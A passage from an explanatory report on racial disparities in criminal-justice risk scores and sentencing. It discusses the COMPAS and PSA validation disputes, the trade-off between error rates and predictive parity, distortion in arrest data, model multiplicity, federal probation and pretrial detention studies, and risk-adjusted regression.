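The tool underestimated the risk of Black defendants in Cook County relative to White defendants, and the underestimate shrank as scores rose but did not reverse. The odds ratio for arrest between Black and White defendants was 1.75 in the low category and 1.75 × 0.65, or about 1.13, in the high category. Hamilton describes the medium and high categories as overestimating the risk of Black defendants because the interaction terms were below 1, but her arrest rates do not support that reading.

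The score was also weak at ranking people by risk. Hamilton notes that some researchers treat an AUC of 0.56 as the start of a small effect and 0.64 as the start of a medium one, while others call anything below 0.60 a failure. Even in the high-risk category, about three in four people had no new arrest.

The Cook County figures are also incomplete, because Hamilton could observe new arrests only among the 36,298 people who left jail, out of 48,318 with scores. Her percentages imply that about 91 percent of low-risk defendants left but only 54 percent of high-risk ones, so outcomes are missing for nearly half of the high-risk group. This is the selective labels problem again. Because of it, and because policing, release decisions and record-keeping differ between Cook County and Kentucky, both the size and the cause of the difference in their results are uncertain. A court cannot assume that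 a validation of the PSA done elsewhere holds for its own defendants, even though the PSA's owner presents it as a national tool.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about race and risk scores began with *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, May 2016), a ProPublica investigation. The journalists obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted anything above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. They checked who faced new charges within two years.

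The analysis focused on two kinds of error. The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had rated as higher risk, was 44.9 percent for Black defendants and 23.5 percent for White defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had rated as low risk, was 28.0 percent for Black defendants and 47.7 percent for White defendants. Both kinds of error made Black defendants look riskier relative to White defendants than their later arrests did.

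Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, analyzed the same data. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It based its argument on positive predictive value, the share of people rated as higher risk who are arrested again. A tool has predictive parity if this share is the same for every group. The criminologist Anthony Flores and colleagues also defended COMPAS, arguing that it was calibrated by race.

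Both sides had described the data correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why. In the Broward data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants had a new arrest within two years. When base rates differ like this, a tool with the same predictive value in both groups cannot also have the same error rates. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. Then:

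FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. Suppose that in both groups 61 percent of the people a tool flags have a new arrest, the overall figure Angwin and colleagues reported for COMPAS, and that the tool misses 30 percent of the people who have a new arrest. Of 1,000 Black defendants, 510 have a new arrest, and the tool flags 357 of them. For those 357 to be 61 percent of everyone flagged, the tool must flag 585 people, including 228 of the 490 Black defendants with no new arrest, or 47 percent. Of 1,000 White defendants, 390 have a new arrest, and the tool flags 273 of them. It must then flag 448 people, including 175 of the 610 White defendants with no new arrest, or 29 percent.

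To bring the false positive rate for Black defendants down to 29 percent without changing the predictive value, the tool would have to miss 57 percent of the Black defendants who have a new arrest. Otherwise, the predictive value would have to differ by race, so that a high rating meant a different chance of arrest for each group. Only a tool that made no mistakes could avoid this choice. Some critics said that the journalists should have counted only scores above 7 as high, but Chouldechova found that the error rates were still far apart at that cut-off.

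Equal base rates make equal error rates possible but do not guarantee them. In Kentucky, the base rates of Black and White defendants differed by less than half a percentage point, and the predictive value was nearly the same. Yet 14.4 percent of Black defendants with no new arrest had a high-risk rating, compared with 8.7 percent of such White defendants, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. Chouldechova's result cannot explain this difference in error rates.

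All of these figures describe scores. A "false positive" in the Broward data is a person with a score above 4 and no new arrest, and the error rate doesn't show whether a judge detained that person, released them or looked at the score. Chouldechova used a hypothetical sentencing policy to show when the error rates would matter. If everyone rated as higher risk received 12 months in jail and everyone else received no sentence, the average sentence among people who would not be rearrested would be about 2.6 months longer for Black defendants than for White defendants, or 12 × (0.449 − 0.235). The effect depends entirely on the policy, because if people with high scores received help with housing instead, the same error rates would give Black defendants more of a benefit.

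### Arrest is not offending

Northpointe, ProPublica and Chouldechova all measured reoffending by new charges or arrests. If police are more likely to arrest one group for the same conduct, a tool can pass every test above and still be wrong about who commits crimes. Suppose police make an arrest for one in five offenses in a heavily patrolled neighborhood and one in ten elsewhere. A person with a 40 percent chance of at least one arrest would commit about 2.3 offenses in the patrolled neighborhood but about 4.8 elsewhere. A validation study based on arrests would treat the same score as accurate for both people.

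In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) scored 10,000 people from the arrest records of Harris County, Texas, on four tools in current use. These included the PSA's new-arrest score and a British scale called OGRS3. Black people scored higher than White people of the same sex, age band and arrest record, by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of the tool's range, depending on the tool.

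The researchers then added offenses that had not led to arrest. They used a national self-report survey for drug use and drunk driving, and a national survey of victims for property crime, assault, robbery and sex offenses. Each survey gave an arrest rate for each group and type of crime. They divided the number of arrests by this rate to estimate the number of crimes, so 100 arrests at a rate of 10 percent imply 1,000 crimes. They then assigned a share of the unobserved crimes to people in the Harris County records, based on each person's history and demographics. When they matched Black and White people on this simulated record instead of on arrests, the gap in scores grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points. A gap of 11 points would equal just over half a point on the PSA's scale from 1 to 6.

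The gap grows because a Black person and a White person who commit the same offenses end up with different numbers of arrests, and the tools count arrests. The study by Zilka and colleagues is good evidence that matching people on arrests can hide a racial gap in scores, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is in any particular court. They applied national arrest rates to one Texas county, and their simulation cannot identify which individuals committed the additional crimes. They also think they probably undercounted unobserved offenses, since many crimes go unreported.

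The length of the follow-up can also change the result. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) reanalyzed the Broward data to see when people were rearrested as well as whether they were. Some people returned to custody for other reasons, such as a breach of probation, before any new arrest, so the researchers used a statistical method that accounts for these interrupted records. They compared Black and White defendants within the same COMPAS risk category and found no significant difference over short periods. In the low-risk category, a significant difference appeared after about nine months, and it remained when they compared people with identical scores.

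The data become strong enough to show a difference at nine months, but the difference may have existed from the first day and become detectable only as arrests accumulated. ProPublica's error rates, combined with Chouldechova's base rates, indicate its direction and rough size. Among people with scores of 4 or below, about 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of White defendants had a new arrest within two years. Among people with higher scores, about 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of White defendants did. A six-month study could thus report that COMPAS was calibrated, while a two-year study could report that it understated the risk of low-scoring Black defendants.

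Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and social support may be the cause, and they recommend help for people in the low-risk category. Their data cannot separate this explanation from heavier policing, because both would lead to earlier and more frequent arrests. COMPAS scores are too low for Black defendants with low scores if these defendants do commit more offenses, but the scores may be accurate or even too high if police just arrest them more often.

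### Distorted data and real differences

*Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, centers on the distinction between two possible sources of racial gaps in predictions. The data may be distorted, so that two groups behave alike but one has more arrests, or the event the tool predicts may really happen more often in one group. Mayson attributes any real difference to segregation, poverty and unequal opportunity, just as she attributes White men's large share of high-stakes financial crime to their hold on senior jobs in finance.

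Marijuana arrests are her clearest example of distortion. Black and White people use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. A tool that predicts "any arrest" will count those extra arrests as higher risk. The remedy for distortion is to predict something else, or to stop using the prediction if no better data exist.

When the difference is real, adjusting the tool has drawbacks. Mayson describes an experiment by the criminologist Richard Berk, who adjusted data on juveniles so that an algorithm would predict rearrest for violence equally often in both racial groups. The algorithm then missed 92 percent of the violent rearrests of White juveniles and 98 percent of those of Black juveniles. Because most violence occurs between people of the same race, and the base rate was higher among Black juveniles, the missed violence would have harmed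 Black people most. Mayson would rather keep accurate predictions and change how courts respond to them, offering high-risk people support where courts now restrain them.

Some scholars argue that police data are too distorted to serve as evidence of crime patterns, so a risk score only repeats past policing. The usual reply is that officers have less discretion over some offenses than others. An officer can choose whether to search for drugs, whereas a robbery usually comes to light because a victim calls the police. Skeem and Lowenkamp therefore regard arrest for a violent offense as a valid measure, free of racial skew in enforcement. Mayson takes no position on whether they are right.

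The criticism is strongest against scores that predict any arrest, such as the PSA's new-arrest score and the general COMPAS score. The outcome they predict groups robbery with drug possession and, in the Broward data, with driving on an expired license. The evidence of distortion is also strongest for such low-level offenses, and drug arrests largely reflect enforcement.

The reply works better for serious violence, but police departments reported an arrest for only 45.6 percent of the violent offenses known to them in 2017, so arrest data miss more than half of these offenses. Arrests for violence are also rarer, which makes them harder to predict. Only 20 percent of the people whom COMPAS flagged for future violence were later arrested for it. Even when the outcome is violence, the tool still uses a person's earlier arrests to calculate the score. If heavier policing has added arrests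 to Black people's records that do not predict violence, a validation study will show less violence among Black people than their scores suggest. Testing for this is more useful than assuming either that arrest records are neutral or that they contain no information.

The choice of outcome does not remove the racial gap in scores either. The Broward analysis that found a 22-point gap in detention under a single threshold already used arrests for violent crime. That gap could reflect a real difference in violence, heavier enforcement or both, and the arrest data cannot show how much each contributes.

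Studies can also count an outcome later than arrest. Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use a tool called RisCanvi, whose developers count only people who receive a new prison sentence and enter prison to serve it within five years of release. This measure excludes arrests that don't lead to prison. It still misses crimes that the police never discover, and it depends on the decisions of prosecutors and judges as well as those of the police.

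### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Even with a carefully chosen outcome, many different models can fit the same records about equally well, so the data do not determine a single correct score for each person. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied how often such models disagree, using 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. They first wrote a program that applied the legal definition of reoffending to prison records, and corrected it until its results matched those of researchers at the Catalan justice department.

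Singh and Castillo then trained simple scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for factors such as age at first offense and level of education. A person whose total passed a threshold counted as a likely reoffender. They kept 78 models that performed nearly as well as the best one they had found and had similarly small differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The number of points for the same factor varied widely among these models.

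Singh and Castillo tested the 78 models on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91 percent of people. All 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent of people. For the rest, the prediction depended on the choice of model, though most of these people were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo point out that agreement could have been much lower, since their mathematical lower bound was well below 91 percent. They studied one prison system and one type of model, so the figure may differ elsewhere.

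For people near the threshold, a rating can depend on which model is used, much as a decision can depend on which judge makes it. Two prisoners with the same record could receive different ratings in two prison systems that each use a valid tool, and neither could point to an error. If one group has more people near the threshold, the choice of model can affect more of its members, even when the models are equally accurate for every group.

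Singh and Castillo propose resolving the doubt in the prisoner's favor by giving each person the lowest score from any of the 78 models. This rule cut the false positive rate from 43.0 to 27.8 percent and raised the false negative rate from 17.0 to 31.1 percent, compared with the average single model trained without the search for smaller group differences. In a group of 1,881 people, 29 percent of whom reoffended, that means wrongly flagging about 200 fewer people and missing about 77 more reoffenders. Overall accuracy rose from 64.6 to 71.2 percent.

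Part of that gain comes from how the researchers had to build their training data. Confirming that a person has stayed out of prison for five years takes five years, so the training set included recent reoffenders but left out recently released people who had not reoffended. About 55 percent of the people in the training set were reoffenders, compared with 29 percent in the test group. Models trained on such data tend to flag too many people, and always picking the lowest score corrects for some of this. Any agency that trains a tool on its latest records would have the same problem.

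Missing more reoffenders still harms the public. Singh and Castillo accept this because a high score can lead to more time in prison, and they would not necessarily apply the rule to decisions about who receives help. In the same test, the existing RisCanvi tool missed far more reoffenders (84.3 percent) but wrongly flagged only 5.2 percent of the people who did not reoffend. Singh and Castillo have not yet tested whether prison staff would make better decisions with the new scores.

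## Court records: who gets probation when similar cases are compared

Court records show what judges did with people who had risk scores, while validation studies only compare the scores with later arrests. Researchers use the records to find cases that look alike on paper and check whether people of different races received different sentences or detention decisions. The results depend heavily on which facts must match for two cases to count as alike.

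### Two stages of a federal sentence

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2023 study covers people sentenced in federal court in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. In earlier studies, the Commission used a single regression of sentence length for all cases and counted probation as zero months. In 2023 it repeated that analysis on 309,411 people and then split sentencing into two decisions.

In the first stage, the Commission estimated the odds that a judge would choose probation alone, without home detention or other confinement, over prison. It included only the 229,444 people for whom probation was legal. This excluded people convicted of the most serious classes of felony or under statutes that forbid probation, and people facing a mandatory minimum sentence. In the second stage, it removed everyone who had received probation and estimated the length of the prison terms.

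Both stages controlled for the type of offense, its seriousness under the guidelines, criminal history, age, education, citizenship, and whether the person pleaded guilty or went to trial. They also controlled for whether the person was in custody at sentencing and whether the sentence fell below the guideline range.

| | Odds of probation alone | Length of prison term | Length of all sentences |
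| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black men, compared with White men | 23.4% lower | 4.7% longer | 13.4% longer |
| Hispanic men, compared with White men | 26.6% lower | 1.9% longer | 11.2% longer |
| Black women, compared with White women | 11.2% lower | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Hispanic women, compared with White women | 29.7% lower | 5.9% shorter | 27.8% longer |
| Women, compared with men | 39.6% higher | 11.3% shorter | 29.2% shorter |

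Only about 6 percent of people received probation in those years, but the choice between probation and prison accounts for most of the sentencing gap between Black and White men. The effect is clearest for Hispanic women, whose prison terms were shorter than White women's. Their longer sentences overall must therefore come from their lower odds of probation.

Among men in prison, Black men's terms were 6.8 percent longer than White men's for terms of up to 18 months and 1.3 percent longer for terms between 18 months and five years. Beyond five years, Black men's terms were about 1 percent shorter. This fits the first-stage results, because cases that end in a short prison term are the ones most likely to have been candidates for probation.

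The second stage can understate a gap because it includes only people whom judges decided to imprison. Suppose six cases in each group deserve 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 months in prison. A judge who gives White men probation in the two mildest cases imprisons the other four for an average of 9 months. If the same judge gives Black men probation only in the mildest case, the other five serve an average of 8 months. The judge is harsher toward Black men, but their average prison term is shorter. Controlling for seriousness removes this problem only to the extent that the records capture seriousness.

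The first stage can miss disparities that arise earlier. A prosecutor who files a charge with a mandatory minimum takes the defendant out of the group eligible for probation. If prosecutors do this more often to Black men in otherwise similar cases, the Commission's comparison of eligible people will not show it. The Commission says it has no ready data on police and prosecutors' decisions, and it does not claim to have identified the cause of any gap.

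### What "23.4 percent less likely" means

The Commission's phrase "less likely" refers to odds. In its logistic model, the coefficient for Black men is −0.266, and e^(−0.266) is 0.766, so the odds are 23.4 percent lower. How much this lowers a person's chance of probation depends on how common probation is in similar cases. The table applies the odds ratio of 0.766 to four starting probabilities.

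| Chance of probation, White man | Chance, Black man in a matching case | Difference | Fall in the chance of probation | Rise in the chance of prison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.9% | 1.1 points | 22% | 1% |
| 20% | 16.1% | 3.9 points | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 43.4% | 6.6 points | 13% | 13% |
| 80% | 75.4% | 4.6 points | 6% | 23% |

"23.4 percent less likely" is therefore nearly right when probation is rare but badly wrong when it is common. For someone who would probably get probation, the chance of prison is more informative, and it rises from 20 to 24.6 percent.

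Most federal cases are near the top of the table. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Proposed Amendments on Sentencing Options* (2026), 12 percent of the 27,656 citizens eligible for probation in fiscal year 2024 received probation alone. Applying the odds ratio to 12 percent gives 9.5 percent, which is 2.5 percentage points lower.

Even that 2.5-point gap is probably too large, because the odds ratio applies to people with matching cases, and the chance of probation varies widely from case to case. Suppose 90 of every 100 eligible White men have a 5 percent chance of probation and the other 10 have a 75 percent chance, for an average of 12 percent. Reducing everyone's odds by 23.4 percent lowers the two chances to 3.9 and 69.7 percent and the average to 10.5 percent, a gap of 1.5 points.

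Comparing odds across types of crime can mislead in the same way. Black men's odds of probation were 40.4 percent lower than White men's in firearms cases, while Hispanic men's odds were 16.1 percent lower in fraud cases. In fiscal year 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission recorded probation alone for 5.0 percent of people sentenced for firearms offenses and 20.2 percent of those sentenced for fraud, theft or embezzlement. If White men's chances of probation were 5 percent in firearms cases and 20 percent in fraud cases, the gaps would be 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points, so the smaller reduction in odds would affect more people per hundred.

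### Grounds for a sentence other than risk

The Commission's model contains no risk score, so it does not compare people at equal risk. Some of its controls predict rearrest, but judges do not necessarily use them to judge that risk. In the model, the odds of probation fell with age, although older people are generally rearrested less often.

Judges also have lawful reasons to treat people of equal risk differently. Federal law requires a sentence to reflect the seriousness of the crime and provide just punishment, deter crime, protect the public from the person, and provide training or treatment where needed. Only some of these purposes depend on risk. Suppose a 55-year-old accountant steals $3 million from a pension fund, a 30-year-old cashes one stolen check, and each has a 15 percent risk of rearrest. A judge who imprisons the accountant and gives the other person probation is acting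 on desert, the idea that punishment should match blame. A difference in treatment between groups is an unwarranted disparity if it remains when the people compared are alike on the lawful grounds for the decision. At sentencing, a gap between groups at equal risk is unwarranted only if their cases are also alike in seriousness and any other lawful ground.

The federal guidelines make seriousness a factor in the choice of sentence. They combine an offense level with a criminal history category to give a range of months, and sort the ranges into four zones.

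| Zone | Lightest sentence the guidelines allow | Share of citizens, 2025 | Received probation alone | Received prison alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Probation alone | 5.5% | 56.0% | 32.4% |
| B | Probation with confinement conditions, such as home detention | 5.2% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| C | Part prison, part supervised confinement outside | 5.5% | 19.6% | 64.7% |
| D | Prison | 83.8% | 3.6% | 92.5% |

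The guidelines are advisory, and judges often depart from them. In fiscal year 2025, 1,111 citizens in Zone D received probation alone, almost as many as the 1,147 in Zone A. Judges sentenced about a third of citizens in Zone A to prison only, although the guidelines allowed probation for all of them.

A person's sentencing zone can be a poor guide to their risk of rearrest. The Commission's 2026 briefing examined citizens eligible for probation who left federal prison or began probation in 2015. Among those in the lowest criminal history category who had received a sentence other than prison, fewer than 25 percent in every zone, and generally fewer than 20 percent, were rearrested within five years. Within a criminal history category, the zone depends only on the offense level, so it mostly reflects the seriousness of the offense. The evidence is not conclusive, because judges chose which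 people in the more severe zones would avoid prison, and those people may have been unusually low-risk.

In January 2026, the Commission proposed widening Zones B and C. Using 2024 cases, it estimated that 6,864 more people eligible for probation would have fallen in Zone B, where the guidelines allow probation with confinement conditions. Judges had already given 20 percent of them some form of probation, so the change could have affected at most about 5,500 people a year. Another 4,061 people would have moved from Zone D to Zone C and become eligible for a sentence served partly outside prison.

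On April 16, the Commission voted for a narrower amendment instead of the wider zones, and it took effect on November 1, 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*). The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Options* (2026) describes a new guideline, §5A1.1, that lists the sentences available in each zone alongside the existing table. New commentary adds that probation and fines serve a punitive function, as imprisonment does. The amendment moves nobody into a different zone, so it can change the rate of probation only if judges make more use of the options they already had.

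### Recommendations to detain

Judges have fewer lawful grounds for confining people before trial than at sentencing. Defendants awaiting trial have not been convicted, so they cannot be punished, and federal judges may detain them mainly to protect the public or to make sure they come to court. Comparing people at equal risk therefore fits the legal standard for detention more closely than the standard for sentencing.

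The largest body of evidence on these decisions is Skeem and colleagues' work on federal pretrial officers. Officers recommended detention 1.34 times as often for Black defendants as for White defendants, and judges' decisions followed almost the same pattern. Judges detained 60.5 percent of Black defendants and 45.1 percent of White defendants, and they agreed with the officer in 87 percent of cases. They may have relied on the officers' recommendations, or both may have reacted to the same facts.

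The earlier finding that official policy accounted for up to 79 percent of the gap in recommendations comes from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a gap an intermediate factor explains. Criminal history alone accounted for about 70 percent of the gap (Pohl, 2023, *Policies, not 'bad apples,' are behind racial disparities in jail, say researchers*). Racial bias among officers also contributed, but Skeem told Pohl that implicit bias training alone would not solve most of the problem.

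Criminal history matters so much partly because of how officers write their reports. An officer interviews the defendant about family, work, money, health and drug use, and lists the person's record, which can run from assaults to traffic tickets. Skeem cited a ten-year-old speeding ticket in the report of someone now facing a drug charge. A report may also list the same offense two or three times. Skeem and her coauthors recommend counting only the parts of a record that best predict violence or a missed court date, counting them once, and giving less weight to old offenses.

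The size of the gap also varies by place. After Skeem and colleagues adjusted the district ratios for the racial makeup of each district's population, nine of the ten highest were in the Northeast or Midwest, and eight of the ten lowest were in the South. The researchers link this to greater racial inequality in housing, income and education in the Northeast and Midwest. But the adjusted ratio compares Black and White defendants as shares of their local populations, so it also reflects whom police arrest and prosecutors charge. It was 25 or more in four districts, while the ratio of detention recommendations averaged only 1.49. Differences that large must arise mostly before the pretrial officer sees the case.

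The national gap between Black and White detention recommendation rates has narrowed. Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya (2024), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, examined 653,643 cases from October 2004 to March 2024. On their trend line, the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate fell from 1.68 to 1.17. Federal detention rates rose over the same period, which could explain part of the fall, because the same percentage-point gap gives a smaller ratio when both rates are higher.

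The ratio began to fall around October 2011, when officers first completed the federal pretrial risk tool, the PTRA, before more than half of hearings. It dropped by 0.08 at first and then by 0.005 a month until 2014. The association between the tool's use and the fall held when Lowenkamp and colleagues controlled for the detention rate and the mix of charges. They do not conclude that the tool caused the fall, because it came into use across the whole system, leaving no comparison group.

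*An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) uses data on both the recommendations of Virginia's pretrial tool and judges' decisions for 1,990 defendants in Prince William County between 2016 and 2019. The tool recommended detention for 19.1 percent of Black defendants and 7.0 percent of White defendants, while judges detained 59.5 percent and 45.0 percent, respectively. The relative risk (the Black rate divided by the White rate) was much larger for the tool (2.7) than for the judges (1.3), but the difference in percentage points was slightly larger for the judges (14.5 compared with 12.1).

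The counts also show that judges detained at least 398 of the 798 Black defendants (50 percent) and 381 of the 933 White defendants (41 percent) whom the tool had not flagged. These are minimums because they assume that judges detained everyone the tool flagged. Judges may have based some of those decisions on facts that the tool ignores. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues also estimate that judges detained 51.4 percent of Black defendants and 39.7 percent of White defendants who would have had no new offense or missed court date if released. That estimate is much less certain because the dataset did not record what released defendants did. It relies instead on a statistical model that treats the tool and the judge as two imperfect measures of the same hidden outcome.

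### How criminal history can be both evidence and distortion

Criminal history can predict rearrest and still produce a gap that has nothing to do with risk, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical example, groups E and F each have 1,000 defendants. A defendant's risk of rearrest or a missed court date is normally 12 percent, but it is 17 percent for people with either an old conviction or no stable address. Nobody has both. In E, 250 people have an old conviction and 400 lack a stable address. In F, 400 have an old conviction and 250 lack a stable address. Both groups therefore have 650 people at 17 percent risk and 350 at 12 percent, which gives a base rate of 15.25 percent.

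Officers recommend detention when they think the risk is above 25 percent. They correctly add 5 points for having no stable address. But their reports list each old conviction three times, and they add 5 points each time, which brings the estimate to 27 percent. They recommend detention for 250 people in group E and 400 in group F. The conviction does indicate higher risk, but the two groups are equally risky, so the whole 15-point gap comes from the extra weight officers give it.

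Suppose that a researcher studies these recommendations and, as is standard, controls for everything in the file, including the conviction. The regression shows no gap, because officers recommended detention for everyone with a conviction and for nobody else, whatever their group. This is the included-variable bias described earlier. The economist and lawyer Ian Ayres made the same point about the *Griggs* case. A regression that controlled for high school diplomas would have hidden the harm that the company's diploma requirement did to Black workers.

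Omitted-variable bias has the opposite effect. Suppose instead that officers recommend detention only for people who have threatened a witness, and that 50 people in E and 100 in F have done so. If the researcher's data do not record threats, the researcher finds a gap of 5 percentage points that looks like discrimination, although officers applied one lawful rule to everyone. Adding more controls reduces omitted-variable bias but can increase included-variable bias, so a researcher cannot avoid both just by adding or removing controls.

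Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose a different approach called risk-adjusted regression, which has three steps.

1. Estimate each person's risk from all the available information, including race and sex.
2. Compare the decisions for each group while controlling only for that estimated risk.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the result.

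In symbols, the second step fits the model

log odds of detention = θ(group) + g(risk)

where g is a flexible curve that describes how detention rises with risk, and θ(group) is the gap between groups at the same risk. Criminal history still counts, but only as far as it changes the estimate of risk. Applied to E and F, the method compares the 650 people in each group whose risk is 17 percent. Officers recommended detention for 38 percent of them in E and 62 percent in F, so the disparity that the standard regression had hidden reappears.

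The first step includes race to make the risk estimates more accurate. In Cook County, Black defendants had more new arrests than White defendants in the same PSA risk category, so a model without race would have underestimated Black defendants' risk of arrest and made some of their detentions look unjustified. Jung and colleagues make the same argument about sex.

The third step deals with omitted variables, though it cannot eliminate them. Suppose that 10 percent of the higher-risk people in E and 20 percent of those in F had made unrecorded threats that officers knew about, and that officers recommended detention for all of them. Among the rest, the detention rates would be 32 percent in E and 52 percent in F. The gap would shrink only from 23 points to 20, so unrecorded threats would have to be far more common in F than in this example to explain all of it. Jung and colleagues use a more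 general calculation that also allows the unrecorded factor to affect the outcome. Readers can then judge whether a factor strong enough to explain the gap is plausible.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. The decision was whether to search the person, and the risk was the chance that they had a weapon. Police searched Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than White pedestrians with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon. The gap was substantially larger than in a standard regression with every available control. It persisted when the model allowed search policies to differ by location, and it appeared to remain even after allowing for substantial hidden factors.

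### Prosecutors, officers and judges

In *Racial bias as a multi-stage, multi-actor problem*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel applied the method to pretrial detention, using ten years of cases from one federal district. Their main analysis covered 4,809 cases involving U.S. citizens, and their main measure of risk was the part of the PTRA that scores criminal history, age and the current charge.

The federal process has two main hearings. At the initial hearing, usually within 48 hours of arrest, the prosecutor decides whether to ask for detention. For some charges, including many violent and drug offenses, the law entitles the prosecutor to a detention hearing on request, and the judge must hold the defendant until that hearing. Pretrial officers investigate in the meantime and make a recommendation. A judge decides whether to detain the defendant at the second hearing, typically within three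 business days.

Grossman and colleagues found that Hispanic defendants were less likely than White defendants of similar risk to be free after the initial hearing, mainly because prosecutors asked for their detention more often. This was partly because the law entitles prosecutors to a hearing for certain charges. Pretrial officers recommended detention more often for Black defendants than for White defendants of similar risk, but there was no matching gap in judges' release decisions. Over the whole process, Hispanic defendants were less likely to be released than White defendants of similar risk, while the estimated difference between Black and White defendants was not statistically significant.

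A study of final decisions alone could therefore miss a gap in the officers' recommendations and the extra days some people spent in jail between hearings. Grossman and colleagues suggest that judges could correct the recommendations because the judges had more information by the second hearing. At the first hearing, they had little to weigh against the prosecutor's request. These results come from one district, so they do not show that judges elsewhere correct officers in the same way.

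The standard regression, which controls for the specific charge and other details of each case, showed a much smaller gap between Hispanic and White defendants than the risk-adjusted one. The standard regression tests for disparate treatment, meaning that an official treated someone differently because of their race, while the risk-adjusted one tests for disparate impact. Grossman and colleagues note that no broad federal law forbids disparate impact in criminal justice, although California and Illinois have extended protections against it to their criminal justice systems.

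Risk-adjusted regression still depends on the quality of the risk estimate, which is subject to the selective labels problem and to any distortion in arrest data. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the method will estimate a higher risk for that group and count some unequal detention as justified. Grossman and colleagues reached similar results with several risk measures, including the PSA, but all of these measures rely on criminal records, so they could share an error that their agreement would not reveal.

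The method also requires an official with a clear, measurable goal, which makes it hard to apply to sentencing. A judge who weighs what an offender deserves against public safety has no fixed rule for trading one off against the other, so no single number can replace the list of controls. A risk score would help, but a researcher would still need a separate measure of how serious the offense was, and prosecutors' charging decisions influence that measure.

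The Sentencing Commission's 2023 study probably has both kinds of bias. It lacks details about the person and the crime that a judge would have known, so some of the gap may be justified. But some of its controls, including custody at sentencing, may hide disparities. Custody was associated with about 95 percent lower odds of probation in the model. If detention before trial was itself unequal, comparing detained Black men only with detained White men leaves out the effect of that inequality on their sentences. But detention may also reflect real signs of danger that are missing from the rest of the data.

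The control for sentences below the guideline range is harder to defend, because the judge's decision to go below the range is often part of the decision to give probation. In 2025, 1,995 of the 3,142 citizens who received probation alone, or 63 percent, were in zones where the guidelines do not provide for it. If judges were less willing to go below the range for Black men, the Commission's model would miss much of that difference, because it compares Black men who received this leniency with White men who also received it. The 23.4 percent could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of unwarranted disparity.

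### Length of probation and revocation

Court records occasionally include risk scores as well as sentences. *Racial Bias and LSI-R Assessments in Probation Sentencing and Outcomes* (2019) examined 11,792 Black and White people on probation who had scores from the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a widely used risk checklist. Among people with low scores, White probationers had received longer sentences than Black probationers. The study found few differences at higher scores and no racial bias in how accurately the scores predicted other probation outcomes.

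This result may not conflict with the Commission's, because the two studies cover different decisions. The LSI-R study included only people on probation. If judges imprisoned some low-risk Black defendants for crimes that would have brought a White defendant probation, the White probationers would include more serious cases and so have longer sentences. Judges may instead have been more lenient toward low-risk Black defendants. To tell which explanation is right, a study would also need scores for the people judges sent to prison.

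The people who handle a case may also affect its outcome. Bowman, Mitchell and colleagues studied felony cases in Florida in *Race and Ethnicity in the Courtroom Workgroup* (*Law and Human Behavior*, October 2026). They found that racially diverse workgroups, the judges and lawyers who process cases together, were generally less punitive, though the patterns differed for Black and Hispanic defendants. The race of a judge or lawyer is not part of the defendant's risk, so the association suggests that outcomes depend partly on how courts make decisions. But places with diverse courtrooms may also differ in their crime, local politics or caseloads.

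People sentenced to probation can still be confined. Probation revocations account for nearly one in four prison admissions in the United States, according to the CUNY Institute for State and Local Governance's *Pathways to Success on Probation*. The Urban Institute's *Examining Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Probation Revocation* studied several sites and found that Black probationers had the highest revocation rates. A gap remained after controlling for other characteristics. Risk scores and criminal history were major contributors to the disparity, so the question of how much weight to give a person's record arises again after sentencing. Someone whose record helped produce a high score may also be supervised more closely, and so have more violations recorded.

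Officers and judges can also affect racial gaps in opposite ways. Minnesota Lawyer (2022) reported on a study of 3,005 people who began probation in Ramsey County, Minnesota, in 2016. Within two years, more than 40 percent had at least one violation. Black and Native American people had higher odds of a violation than White people, but lower odds of revocation. The researchers suggested that courts may be correcting for the high rate at which officers report violations by these groups.

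The same pattern could arise without correction. If officers report Black and Native American probationers for less serious breaches, a court that applies one standard to everyone will revoke probation less often in their cases. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on how serious each violation was, or a rule change limiting when courts can revoke probation, such as North Carolina's 2011 reform.

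## Natural experiments: equally risky people before different judges and rules

Revocation rates alone could not show whether judges in Ramsey County were correcting for officers' reports. The outcome test, which Gary Becker proposed for detecting prejudice, compares how decisions turned out instead of how often officials made them.

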